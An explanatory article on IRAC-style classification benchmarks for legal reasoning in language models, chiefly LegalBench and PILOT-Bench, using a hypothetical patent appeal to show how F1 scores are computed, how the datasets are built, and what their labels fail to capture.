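# IRAC-style classification benchmarks for legal reasoning in language models: what they measure and what they miss

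## Legal analysis in four steps, and how a classification score is computed

Law students learn to analyse a problem in four steps, known by their initials as IRAC: identify the legal issue, state the rule that governs it, apply the rule to the facts, and draw a conclusion. Researchers have turned some of these steps into classification tests for language models. The model reads a case, or a question about one, and picks from a list of possible answers. A script compares each pick with the answer on record and computes a score. The main examples are LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks that lawyers helped to write, and PILOT-Bench, which draws on US patent appeals. Some researchers treat high scores on such tests as evidence of legal reasoning. How well the scores support that conclusion depends partly on what IRAC describes and partly on how the scores are computed.

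### A patent appeal in four steps

In a hypothetical case, an inventor applies for a patent on a travel mug with a temperature sensor in the lid and a light that glows red while the drink is too hot. The application ends with ten claims, the numbered sentences that define what the inventor would own. The patent examiner rejects all ten as obvious, citing an earlier patent for a travel mug with a battery and a small display in its lid and another for a baby bottle with a heat sensor and a red warning light. The examiner also rejects claims 6 to 10 as unclear because they put the light "on the mug" without saying where. The inventor argues against the rejections, but the examiner rejects the claims again. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains that an applicant whose claims have been rejected twice may appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). On appeal, the Board agrees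 with the examiner that all ten claims are obvious, but agrees with the inventor that claims 6 to 10 are clear.

The issue is the legal question. This appeal raises two issues, whether the mug would have been obvious and whether claims 6 to 10 are clear enough, and each needs its own analysis. Georgia State University's student guide, *The IRAC Model of Legal Reasoning*, has students repeat the whole process for every issue. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split about 330,000 Italian tax judgments by issue, because a single judgment typically settles several largely unrelated questions.

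Section 103 of the US patent statute sets the rule for obviousness. It bars a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the filing date, despite its differences from the prior art (what was already known). USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* list three factual questions to answer before reaching that legal conclusion: what the prior art contains, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled the ordinary practitioner is. The examiner must also weigh any evidence such as commercial success or unexpected results. The Supreme Court has added that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious when it yields only predictable results.

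Section 112 requires patent claims to be clear. Under USPTO's *Claims Must Particularly Point Out and Distinctly Claim the Invention*, a claim fails this requirement if a skilled reader, interpreting its words as broadly as is reasonable, could read it in more than one reasonable way. A claim does not fail merely because it is broad.

In the application step, the Board applies these rules to the mug. The earlier mug lacks only the sensor and the warning light, and the baby bottle has both. The inventor objects that nobody who designs travel mugs looks at baby bottles. The Board answers that prior art may come from another field if it bears on the same problem, and that both products have to warn someone about a hot drink. A sensor should work in a lid much as it works in a bottle, and the inventor has shown no surprising result. On clarity, the Board finds that "on the mug" covers the lid,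 the handle and the side. That is broad, but anyone can tell whether a given light is on the mug.

The conclusion is that all ten claims are obvious and that claims 6 to 10 are not unclear. Under USPTO's *Decision by Board*, upholding a rejection on any one ground counts as affirming the examiner on that claim, except for a ground that the Board specifically reverses. So the inventor wins on clarity for claims 6 to 10 but still gets no patent. Recording the outcome by claim gives ten "affirmed" labels, while recording it by ground gives one "affirmed" and one "reversed".

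Most of the legal work in the mug appeal is in the application step, which is easy to skip. Mary Beth Beazley, one of the law teachers who contributed to The Second Draft's *The Value of IRAC* (1995), shows her students a syllogism in IRAC form: all human beings are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal. When she asks what is wrong with it, someone points out that nobody has explained that men are human beings. That gap is harmless, but the matching gap in the appeal is whether a mug designer would look at a baby bottle, and the inventor's whole case on obviousness depends on it.

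### Outcome first, reasons afterwards

Law teachers have argued about IRAC for decades, often over whether it is too simple. In the same collection, Jane Kent Gionfriddo describes a problem in which the courts ask "where, when and how" a victim's injuries enter a bystander's consciousness. A student can quote that standard perfectly without knowing why some past bystanders met it and others did not, because the courts left that reasoning implicit and the student has to extract it from a group of cases. Charles Calleros defends IRAC by interpreting it broadly. He argues that the rule step can run to several pages if the law is uncertain, and the writer is still applying a major premise to a minor one. Both assume that the reasoning, simple or complex, produces the result.

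Joseph Hutcheson's *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) describes how he worked as a federal trial judge in Texas. He decided plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. In difficult ones he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for "the hunch". In one patent trial, one side called the device an invention of the highest order and the other called it a mere mechanical advance. Hutcheson announced from the bench that he would wait to see whether his mind gave back an answering flash. When it did, he found invention and infringement and wrote an opinion in support of the hunch, and both sides accepted the result. On this account, a judge first senses which way a case should go and then looks for a legal category that supports that result. The members of the mug panel might likewise have thought "baby bottle with a handle" on the first page of the file and written up the three factual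 questions afterwards, and their opinion would look the same.

Experiments with real judges lend this limited support. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's characteristics and discussed the precedent and policy instead, which is close to what Hutcheson would predict. But the study had only 32 judges and one case. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) ran a larger, pre-registered experiment with 61 federal judges and a car accident case. They found no evidence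 that sympathy affected decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), 91 students at elite US schools followed the law and ignored sympathy, while 31 federal judges did the reverse. The judges' results look so much like the 2016 experiment that they probably should not count as separate evidence. The students' results are new, and they fit the idea that IRAC describes how people reason while they are learning legal reasoning.

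The usual reply to Hutcheson is that IRAC was never a theory of how judges reach decisions. *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) explains the distinction behind this reply. Discovery is how a judge actually reaches a decision, and justification is how the judge publicly defends it. The legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, who made the distinction influential, used it to settle an older dispute by arguing that legal formalists had been studying justification and their realist opponents discovery. On this view, a hunch can cause a decision that a syllogism justifies. Hutcheson partly concedes this when he says that he is writing about the decision itself "as opposed to the apologia for that decision".

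Discovery and justification are less separate than the reply requires. Silveira reports Bruce Anderson's argument that testing a proposed solution takes as much insight as finding one, so judges go on discovering while they justify. *The architecture of argument*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's advice on judgment writing, accepts that judges often discover the case as they write it, and warns them only against taking the reader through the same process. A Board member who tries to write a paragraph upholding the clarity rejection and cannot make it work may well reach the opposite conclusion.

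The reply is good enough for testing language models, but it limits what a score can show. The answers on record come from written decisions or lawyers' written analysis, both of which are justifications. A model that matches them has reached the same stated grounds and outcome, but the match doesn't show how it got there. *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (Berger, 2013) draws on research that treats intuition as the recognition of a pattern stored in memory. A model could similarly learn from patent files that certain wording usually goes with a certain outcome, and it would earn the same score as a model that compared the mug with the bottle.

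### From cases to a score

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the correct one. In a legal benchmark, the phenomenon might be issue-spotting, the task a set of appeals, and the metric one of the formulas below. The recorded answer for each case is called its label.

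Classification tasks come in two forms. In a multi-class task, each case has exactly one correct label out of several. For example, the model must say whether the Board affirmed, affirmed in part or reversed. In a multi-label task, a case may have several correct labels. "Which sections of the statute are in dispute?" is a multi-label question, and the complete answer for the mug is §103 and §112.

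Scoring starts with three counts for each label. A true positive (TP) is a case where the model gives the label and the record has it. A false positive (FP) is a case where the model gives it and the record does not. A false negative (FN) is a case where the record has it and the model leaves it out. Then, for that label:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

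Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are right, and recall is the share of the label's real occurrences that the model finds. F1 balances the two and stays low if either is low. There are two common ways to get from single labels to a whole test:

micro-F1 = 2 × (sum of TP) / (2 × (sum of TP) + sum of FP + sum of FN), with the sums taken over all labels

macro-F1 = (sum of the F1 scores of all labels) / (number of labels)

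Micro-F1 pools the counts, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 gives a label that occurs once the same weight as a label that occurs a thousand times. The strictest measure ignores the single labels and looks at whole cases:

exact match = (cases where the model gives the complete correct set and nothing else) / (all cases)

Four invented appeals show how much these can differ. The possible labels are §102 (the invention is not new), §103 and §112. The last column is a trivial baseline that always gives the most common label.

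| Case | Labels on record | Model's answer | Always §103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mug) | §103, §112 | §103, §112 | §103 |
| 2 | §103 | §103, §112 | §103 |
| 3 | §103 | §112 | §103 |
| 4 | §102 | §102 | §103 |

For §103 the model has two true positives (cases 1 and 2), no false positives and one false negative (case 3). Its precision is 2/2 = 1, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 is 4/5 = 0.80. For §112 it has one true positive and two false positives, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2/4 = 0.50. For §102 it makes no errors, so its F1 is 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, (0.80 + 0.50 + 1) / 3 = 0.77. Micro-F1 uses the pooled counts of four true positives, two false positives and one false negative, which give 8/11 = 0.73. The baseline's F1, computed the same way, is 6/7 on §103 and zero on the other two labels.

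| Score | Model | Always §103 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

By exact match, the model scores no higher than a baseline that always answers §103. The model gets no credit in case 2, where it found the right section but added a wrong one, while the baseline gets full credit in cases 2 and 3. Their micro-F1 scores are close because §103 makes up three of the five reference labels. Only macro-F1 shows that the baseline misses every other section.

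A weakness of macro-F1 is that a handful of decisions can change it substantially when a few labels are very rare. Here, the label §102 occurs only in case 4. If the model had answered §103 in that case, its F1 on §102 would have dropped from 1 to 0, its F1 on §103 from 0.80 to 0.67, and its macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.39.

In a multi-class task, micro-F1 equals exact match, the share of cases the model gets right. Every wrong answer is a false positive for the label the model gave and a false negative for the correct label, so the total false positives and total false negatives both equal the number of errors. Suppose the Board affirmed in cases 1 to 3 and reversed in case 4. A model that always answers "affirmed" scores 0.75 on both measures but only 0.43 on macro-F1, which averages F1 scores of 6/7 and zero over the two outcomes that occur. Outcomes are also uneven at the real Board, which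 affirmed in 59.7% of the 3,227 appeals it decided between October 2025 and April 2026, according to USPTO's *PTAB Appeal Statistics* (2026).

### Whether the score measures the skill

A score can be computed correctly and still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers needed it for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Legal reasoning is also that sort of trait. Bean and colleagues list several kinds of construct validity, three of which matter most for legal benchmarks.

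Content validity concerns whether a test's tasks represent all the important parts of a skill. IRAC helps because it divides the skill into parts that a tester can measure one at a time, but some parts fit a label better than others. In the mug appeal, "§103, §112" captures the issues and "affirmed" captures the conclusion. The dispute over whether mug designers look at baby bottles has no label, so a test made up only of labels leaves it out.

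Convergent validity is the degree to which a test agrees with other tests of the same ability. If law professors graded the same models' written answers and ranked the models in a quite different order, then the labels or the professors' grades would be measuring something other than legal reasoning. A good test should also not track unrelated skills. Bean and colleagues note that about a fifth of benchmarks demand a specific output format, which can be hard for a model. A model that knows the law but gets the format wrong then scores as if it didn't know the law.

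A benchmark has predictive validity if models that score higher on it also do better work later. For a law firm or a patent office, that means better work on next month's files, where nobody has written the decision yet and the possible grounds are not given in a list.

Benchmark makers often don't address these questions. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the new test with similar ones, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

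## How the tests are built: questions written by lawyers and labels taken from decisions

Testing a model on one step of legal analysis requires problems with correct answers. Lawyers can write both, or researchers can collect cases that a court or agency has already decided and take the answers from the official record. LegalBench relies mostly on lawyers, and PILOT-Bench relies on the records of the US patent appeals board.

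Hiring lawyers to label data is expensive. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LEGALBENCH*, cite an estimate of $2 million for a dataset of 500 labelled contracts. The patent office already records the issues and outcome of each appeal, so those labels cost a researcher almost nothing. But a lawyer who writes a question can make sure that the answer depends on the rule she wants to test, while a researcher using patent office records is limited to what the office kept for other purposes.

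### Questions written by lawyers

LegalBench began with 44 tasks. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022), a group of lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, wanted to know which kinds of legal reasoning a general-purpose language model could do. Earlier legal benchmarks suited older models, which had to train on many labelled examples of each task. Newer models could learn a task from written instructions and a handful of examples, so a test no longer needed thousands of labelled texts. The group estimated that a legal professional could write a new task in a matter of hours, and invited anyone with the expertise to contribute one with at least 50 test items.

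A 50-item task gives an imprecise score. If a model answers 40 of 50 items correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so one small task can only separate models that differ a lot. The plan depended on having many such tasks.

Guha and colleagues used IRAC to sort the tasks, and only 12 of the original 44 tested an IRAC step. The other 32 came from an existing collection of contracts, and the model had to say whether a clause was of a certain type. Lawyers do this work all the time, but it doesn't involve applying a rule to facts, so the prototype kept these tasks in a separate group. Of the 12 IRAC tasks, ten tested application and conclusion, one tested rules, and one tested issues. The issue task was a stopgap that Guha and colleagues offered only as an illustration. The model received fact patterns from three of the other tasks and had to say which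 task each came from.

The 2023 version of LegalBench has 162 tasks from 36 sources. Some tasks repackage published datasets, others use previously unreleased data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research, and contributors wrote the rest for the benchmark. All contributors are among the paper's 40 authors. The organisers vetted each submission for legal correctness and sorted the tasks into six categories.

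| Category | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Decide whether some facts raise a given legal question or area of law |
| Rule-recall | 5 | State a legal rule, or answer a question about what the rule is |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Give the legal outcome of some facts under a stated rule |
| Rule-application | the same 12 | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome |
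| Interpretation | 118 | Extract or classify something in a legal text, such as a contract clause |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Say what a passage of legal argument does, such as defining a term |

These numbers come from the task-by-task list in the paper. A summary a page earlier gives 16 issue tasks and 16 application and conclusion tasks, but only the list's numbers add up to 162. Either way, the IRAC steps are a small part of LegalBench. They account for 34 of the 162 tasks in the list, and interpretation accounts for almost three-quarters, so an average over all the tasks mostly measures how well a model reads contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies.

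Sixteen of the 17 issue-spotting tasks use posts from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles. Each task covers one area of law. In the public benefits task, the model has to classify whether a post discusses benefits or social services that people can get from the government. One poster, who was living on support from social services, asked why the agency had demanded a year of bank information. The label is "yes", and a script checks whether the model's answer matches it.

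For any given area of law, most posts are labelled "no", so the script reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct answers on "yes" posts and the share on "no" posts. If 10 posts out of 100 concern benefits, a model that always answers "no" is right 90 times, but its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which is what a coin flip would get on average.

This is easier than a lawyer's job because the question already names the issue. For the travel mug in the patent appeal, the question would be, "Does this case raise a problem of unclear claims?" A lawyer reading the file has to think of clarity without help, and also has to rule out problems that nobody has mentioned. In 2022, Guha and colleagues set out a stricter standard, under which the model should state the issue itself and not add unrelated ones.

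Rule-recall tasks contain no case facts. In rule_qa, for example, one question is what the four requirements are for certifying a class action under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and the reference answer is numerosity, commonality, typicality and adequacy. Other questions are about where a law is codified. A person with legal training marks the answers by hand, because a model can state a rule correctly in many different words. The 2022 standard required the model to give every element of the rule and add nothing else. Some other rule tasks avoid hand marking by using yes/no questions, for instance on the citizenship requirements of various countries.

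In rule-conclusion tasks, the prompt gives the model the rule. In one task, the model must decide which body of law governs a contract. The prompt explains that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of commercial laws that US states have adopted, covers sales of goods, meaning movable, tangible things, while the common law covers contracts for services and real estate. It then describes a contract in which Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50. The correct answer is "UCC", and the model is scored only on its answer.

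Other conclusion tasks take the same form with harder rules. Six concern diversity jurisdiction, which lets federal courts hear some disputes between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. The simplest has one plaintiff, one defendant and one claim. The hardest has two plaintiffs and two defendants, with two claims against each defendant, so the model has to add up amounts as well as compare states. Guha and colleagues wrote sentence templates for these tasks and had a program fill in the parties and the sums.

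Rule-application uses the same problems, with an added instruction to explain the answer. A grader then judges each explanation on two criteria. It is correct if it contains no error in the rule, the facts, the outcome, the logic or the arithmetic. It contains analysis if it draws the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. Guha and colleagues illustrate this with three explanations of the bike sale:

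| Explanation of the bike sale | Correct? | Analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| The common law governs it, because the common law governs all goods | No | Not counted |
| The UCC governs it, with the facts and the rule restated | Yes | No |
| The UCC governs it, because a bike is a good and the UCC governs all goods | Yes | Yes |

Like the syllogism about Socrates, the second explanation contains nothing false but leaves out the only step that needed any thought.

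A script can check whether a model wrote "UCC", but it can't grade a written explanation well, because two good explanations may share few words and a bad one may reach the right outcome. In one of the diversity jurisdiction problems, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correctly answered that the federal court had no jurisdiction, since the sum is too small. But it also wrote that the parties "are not diverse" because they come from different states, which is the reverse of the rule. This answer gets full marks if only the conclusion is scored. GPT-4, its successor, correctly classified a statement about a driver being on his phone as hearsay and recited each element of the hearsay rule. The grader still found the analysis missing, because GPT-4 never explained what the phone had to do with whether the driver was negligent.

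So a person with legal training read the explanations, using an answer guide for each task that lists the necessary inferences and common errors. Grading by hand limited how much the team could test. They graded three of their 20 models, reasoning that mainly larger models could write such explanations, and a sample of 30 problems for each diversity task.

LegalBench also leaves out the hardest kind of application, questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". Guha and colleagues included only questions they consider to have objectively correct answers, and they say the benchmark does not help to evaluate the others. Experienced patent lawyers could argue either way about whether someone who designs travel mugs would look at baby bottles, whereas anyone who has read the rule in the bike problem knows that a bike is a good. A high score on LegalBench's application tasks is evidence that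 a model can connect a clear rule to clear facts, but the disputes in appeals that reach a board are usually less clear-cut. The benchmark's texts are short, because models in 2022 could read only a few pages at a time, and its questions lean heavily towards American law and contracts.

### Labels taken from decisions

*PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses real *ex parte* appeals, the procedure in the mug example. The patent office publishes the Board's decisions, each with structured metadata that lists the date, parties, legal issues and outcome.

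One example in PILOT-Bench is an appeal by Samsung SDI over a battery module with a chamber that catches gas escaping from several battery cells. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board decided it in March 2019. The patent office's record lists section 103 of the patent statute, on obviousness, as the issue, section 134, on appeals to the Board, as the authority, and "Affirmed" as the outcome. PILOT-Bench derives the labels "103", "Others" and "Affirmed" from this record, without a lawyer having to read the file. Section 134 becomes "Others" because it appears as boilerplate.

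Jang and colleagues began with 25,829 decisions and 176,627 metadata records, and several filters reduced the number of cases.

| Step | Decisions left |
|---|---|
| Download decisions from the patent office | 25,829 |
| Keep those from 2006 onwards, since a patent lasts about 20 years | 22,439 |
| Keep those with a cover page | 18,738 |
| Remove duplicates, follow-up decisions, separate opinions, and decisions without the main sections | 18,049 |
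| Match each decision to the text of the patent application | 15,482 |

The decisions are PDF files, so the team first ran text recognition on them. The third step removed 3,700 cases that lacked a cover page, because these tended to have unusual layouts that made their sections hard to find. The team also removed dissents and concurrences, because a judge who disagrees with the majority gives reasons that conflict with the single label for the case. OpenAI's o3 model then divided each decision into sections. If it could not find a statement of the case or an analysis, the decision was removed, as happened when the Board had dismissed an appeal because the applicant had abandoned it.

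The next step, removing the Board's own view from the text, matters most for what the test measures. A PTAB decision mixes both sides' arguments with the Board's view, and a model that reads that view can find the outcome without reasoning about the arguments. For example, the words "we are not persuaded" after the inventor's argument reveal the outcome. The team therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort every sentence into one of four roles: the appellant's arguments, the examiner's findings, the Board's opinion, and facts. The tested model receives only the appellant's arguments and the examiner's findings. In the mug appeal, it would read that the inventor thinks mug designers ignore baby bottles, and that the examiner relies on the earlier mug and the bottle. It would not read the Board's answer that both products have to warn someone about a hot drink.

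The parties' two parts average about 300 words each, and the Board's opinion about 820. The model's input is therefore typically about 600 words from two sections that together average nearly 1,900. The input omits both the opinion and the "facts" sentences, though the facts might help a reader apply the law.

Nobody checked the sorting of the sentences by hand. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) list this as a limitation in a later version of the paper and add that misclassified sentences may affect the tasks that use them. They also did not correct the recognised text line by line against the PDFs. TeamLab's *Dataset Card for PILOT-Bench*, the documentation published with the data, gives a milder warning of rare split errors or noise.

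*Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how hard this kind of sorting is for people. After six hours of training, two law students labelled passages in US tax opinions as rule, analysis, conclusion, background facts or procedural history. On the ten opinions that both students marked, their agreement was 0.88 for background facts but only 0.61 for rules and 0.57 for analysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

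PILOT-Bench's roles are probably easier to assign, because they mostly depend on who is speaking, and a sentence that begins "Appellant argues" is clear. Other sentences are ambiguous. "The earlier mug has a battery and a small display in its lid" could be a neutral fact, an examiner's finding, or the Board's own finding. The tested model receives the sentence only if Gemini labels it an examiner's finding. Gemini also found no appellant's arguments in about 600 of the 18,049 decisions and no examiner's findings in about 280, so some cases may have reached the tested models with one side missing.

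Jang and colleagues took the arguments from the Board's account of the briefs, not from the briefs that the inventor and the examiner filed. The Board wrote that account knowing which side would win, so it may summarise an argument it is about to reject in one dismissive line and carefully set out one it is about to accept. Removing the Board's opinion, even perfectly, removes the explicit answer but doesn't restore the arguments as the parties made them.

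The last step matches each decision to its patent application by application number, which removes about 2,500 more cases. By default, the tested model's input does not include the patent text. Jang and colleagues add the claims in only one variant of the input, which more than doubles the average prompt length.

The model then gets instructions, a list of possible labels with definitions, and the two blocks of text, but no solved examples. There are three tasks, one of which has two versions.

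| Task | IRAC step | Possible labels | How many to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue Type | Issue | Sections 101, 102, 103 and 112 of the patent statute, and Others | All that apply |
| Board Authorities | Rule | Regulations 1.131, 1.132, 41.50, 41.50(a), (b), (c), (d) and (f), and Others | All that apply |
| Subdecision, fine | Conclusion | 23 outcomes, and Others | One |
| Subdecision, coarse | Conclusion | Six outcomes, and Others | One |

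Issue Type is the most natural fit. The metadata contained six sections of the statute, and Jang and colleagues kept the four most common grounds. Besides §102, §103 and §112 (which also covers how well the application describes the invention), these include §101, on whether the invention is the kind of thing that can be patented at all. The mug appeal would get "103" and "112". Unlike a LegalBench model, which answers yes or no about one area of law, a PILOT-Bench model has to pick every disputed ground from the list, so it can miss an issue or include one that isn't in dispute. It still chooses from a list of five, and the section number often appears in the text because the examiner usually states which part of the statute the rejection rests on. In the dataset card's sample text, for example, the examiner maintains a rejection "under 35 U.S.C. 103".

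Board Authorities stands in for the rule step, but its labels are procedural regulations of the patent office, whereas the rule that decides the mug appeal is the obviousness test in section 103. Regulation 41.50(b) applies when the Board rejects claims on a new ground the examiner had not used. Regulation 41.50(f) covers extensions of time, and Regulation 1.132 lets an applicant submit sworn evidence against a rejection, such as proof of commercial success. Jang and colleagues chose the regulations because they regard them as the operative authority in these appeals. A model could get this label right without having learned anything about obviousness, or get it wrong despite being able to recite the test. LegalBench's question about class actions is much closer to what a law teacher means by the rule step. If the record lists no authority, the case gets the label "Others", as the Samsung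 case did for its boilerplate citation.

Subdecision covers the outcome. The six coarse outcomes are affirmed, affirmed in part and reversed, each with or without a new ground of rejection. The fine version adds rarer results such as "Vacated" or "Reversed and Remanded". Jang and colleagues count "Others" among the 23 fine or six coarse labels, but their lists include it in addition to those, so a model chooses among 24 or seven. Each case has one outcome, however many claims and grounds it involves. In the mug appeal the examiner's rejection of all ten claims stands, so the label would presumably be "Affirmed", which would not show that the inventor won on clarity. Whether the labels in general match the law and the decisions needs a separate check.

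No PILOT-Bench task covers the application step. Jang and colleagues explain that application "requires multi-step reasoning that connects legal rules to case-specific facts", which they consider beyond the scope of classification, and they leave it to future text-generation tasks. This is a reasonable explanation of why a label cannot capture application, and LegalBench's need for hand grading supports it.

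A model that weighed both sides' arguments properly would predict outcomes well, but a correct prediction does not show that the model weighed them. Jang and colleagues, however, take roughly the view that the outcome task still tests application when they say that their inputs test whether a model can compare and synthesise conflicting arguments.

### Why test one step at a time

IRAC has become a common way to organise legal benchmarks, as Brena and colleagues note. The main argument for it is that it locates errors. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* that it isolates abilities that a single accuracy score would merge. In their pilot test on human rights law, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 had overall scores between 0.339 and 0.577, while scores on the separate tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. Thais and colleagues also changed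 the last step from a conclusion to proposed remedies, because people who work on human rights rarely deliver a verdict and more often have to say what a government or company should do.

In the first LegalBench experiments, Guha and colleagues found a gap between a model's conclusions and its explanations that a single score would have missed. In 2022, they prompted the largest GPT-3 model to reason step by step through problems about personal jurisdiction, which concerns whether a court has power over a defendant. The model scored 0.79 on conclusions but 0.40 on explanations. On diversity jurisdiction, it scored 0.78 on both. The conclusion scores are macro-F1 and the explanation scores are accuracy, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference in metrics is unlikely to explain such a large gap on one task and none on the other. Conclusion scores alone would have suggested that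 the model was about equally reliable on both tasks.

Knowing which step failed also helps a user decide how to fix it. If a model doesn't know a rule, a lawyer can paste the rule into the prompt, but that won't help if the model knows the rule and misapplies it. Guha and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 in 2023, using one prompt that only named the rule and another that spelled it out. The longer prompt clearly improved scores on the UCC task, a trademark task and two of the diversity tasks. On the others it made little difference or lowered scores somewhat, because GPT-3.5 either already knew the rule or found the facts too hard.

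Lawyers who write their own questions can locate errors even more precisely by grouping the problems by the point each one tests. GPT-4 classified 97% of ordinary hearsay correctly, but only 45% of statements offered for some purpose other than proving that they are true. The groups, of 29 and 20 problems, are too small for firm conclusions, but 45% on a yes/no question suggests that GPT-4 had not learned that part of the rule. Labels from official records don't allow this grouping, because the patent office, for example, does not record whether an obviousness case depended on the field of the prior art or on unexpected results.

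Comparing one step with another is riskier. LegalBench's issue problems come mostly from Reddit posts and its conclusion problems mostly from invented facts, so a model may do better on issues simply because it reads forum posts well. Guha and colleagues point out this weakness in their data. GPT-3.5 beat Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, on 12 of the 16 Reddit tasks, but Claude-1 won on the only issue task from another source. PILOT-Bench is better because all its tasks use the same 15,482 cases. Its tasks differ in other ways, though. If a model scores low on Board Authorities and high on Issue Type, the reason may only be that the procedural labels are harder to guess from the parties' arguments, rather than that the model spots issues well and forgets rules.

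Scoring by label also takes little work. Jang and colleagues ran nine models on three versions of the input, with four sets of labels, for nearly all of their 15,482 cases, which produced about 1.7 million answers, too many for a team of lawyers to read. With so many cases, the margin of error on a PILOT-Bench accuracy score is under one percentage point, compared with 11 points for a LegalBench task with 50 items. These margins cover only chance variation, so adding cases doesn't correct for wrong labels or a faulty role split.

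Because a script does the scoring, answer format affects the results. On LegalBench's issue tasks, Vicuna-7B scored 3.9 out of 100, while always answering "no" would have scored 50. Guha and colleagues traced its low scores to poorly formed outputs such as blank spaces and random characters. In PILOT-Bench's test, some models answered "102(b)", a subsection, when the list of possible answers had only "102". Jang and colleagues repaired broken formatting in the smaller models' outputs, taking care not to change their meaning, and allowed up to ten retries per answer.

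Anyone can repeat these tests. The problems, labels and formula stay the same, so a score from this year can be compared with one from three years ago. Hand grading is harder to reproduce because another grader may be stricter, though LegalBench's published answer guides reduce the difference. The 2022 plan was to run LegalBench on each new model as it came out. But a model's training data may include a test that anyone can download. Guha and colleagues list which of their tasks were already online in 2023, including the hearsay and diversity problems. PILOT-Bench is exposed in a different way, because the patent office publishes the full decisions. A model's training data may include the Board's opinion on the Samsung battery, even though the benchmark removes that opinion from the prompt.

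As a result, these benchmarks test the steps of IRAC separately. On a law exam each step builds on the one before, but Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench does not work this way. The model spots an issue in one person's post and applies a rule to somebody else's bike. Jang and colleagues follow the order of IRAC but also treat their tasks as independent, so an error in one has no effect on the others. In the mug appeal, for example, the Board reversed the examiner on clarity and affirmed only on obviousness. A model that reports that only clarity is in dispute and predicts "Affirmed" loses marks on the issue and gets full marks on the conclusion. Together its answers imply that the Board affirmed on clarity, a mistake that neither score reveals. Since PILOT-Bench's labels all belong to the same cases, a researcher could at least count how often a model gets both the issue and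 the outcome right.

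## What the labels record: checking multi-label legal data against the law

Such a count would still assume that the labels are right. PILOT-Bench takes its labels from the patent office's database, which presumably records the outcomes of appeals accurately. But the office doesn't keep that database to test legal reasoning, and an accurate entry can be a poor answer to a benchmark question. Data from human rights and immigration cases have some of the same problems.

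### One outcome for several rulings

PILOT-Bench would record the mug appeal as "Affirmed", which leaves out the inventor's win on clarity. That win still counts under Regulation 41.50(a)(1), reproduced in USPTO's *1213 Decision by Board*, and could matter if the inventor later submitted narrower claims that still put the light "on the mug".

According to IPWatchdog's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2017), the office labels an appeal as affirmed if every claim stays rejected for at least one reason, and as affirmed in part only if at least one claim survives. Suppose the examiner had rejected claims 1 to 5 as obvious and claims 6 to 10 as unclear, with no overlap. The Board could have written the same two analyses, but the label would have been "Affirmed-in-Part", because claims 6 to 10 would survive. So the label depends on how the rejections overlap as well as on whether the Board upholds them.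 In the original appeal, a model that got the law on clarity wrong could still answer "Affirmed" and be right.

IPWatchdog cites an estimate that 35% to 45% of these appeals involve more than one ground of rejection. "Affirmed" makes up 53.5% of PILOT-Bench's coarse outcomes. If affirmed appeals are as likely as others to involve several grounds, then between 19% and 24% of the benchmark's cases, or roughly 2,900 to 3,700, are affirmances in which the applicant could have won on one ground without the label recording it. The number of cases where this happened must be smaller, and it can't be determined from the labels. "Reversed" is less ambiguous, since a full reversal should mean that no rejection of any claim survived. Even then the applicant may not get a patent, because, according to the USPTO, a reversal does not direct the examiner to allow the claims.

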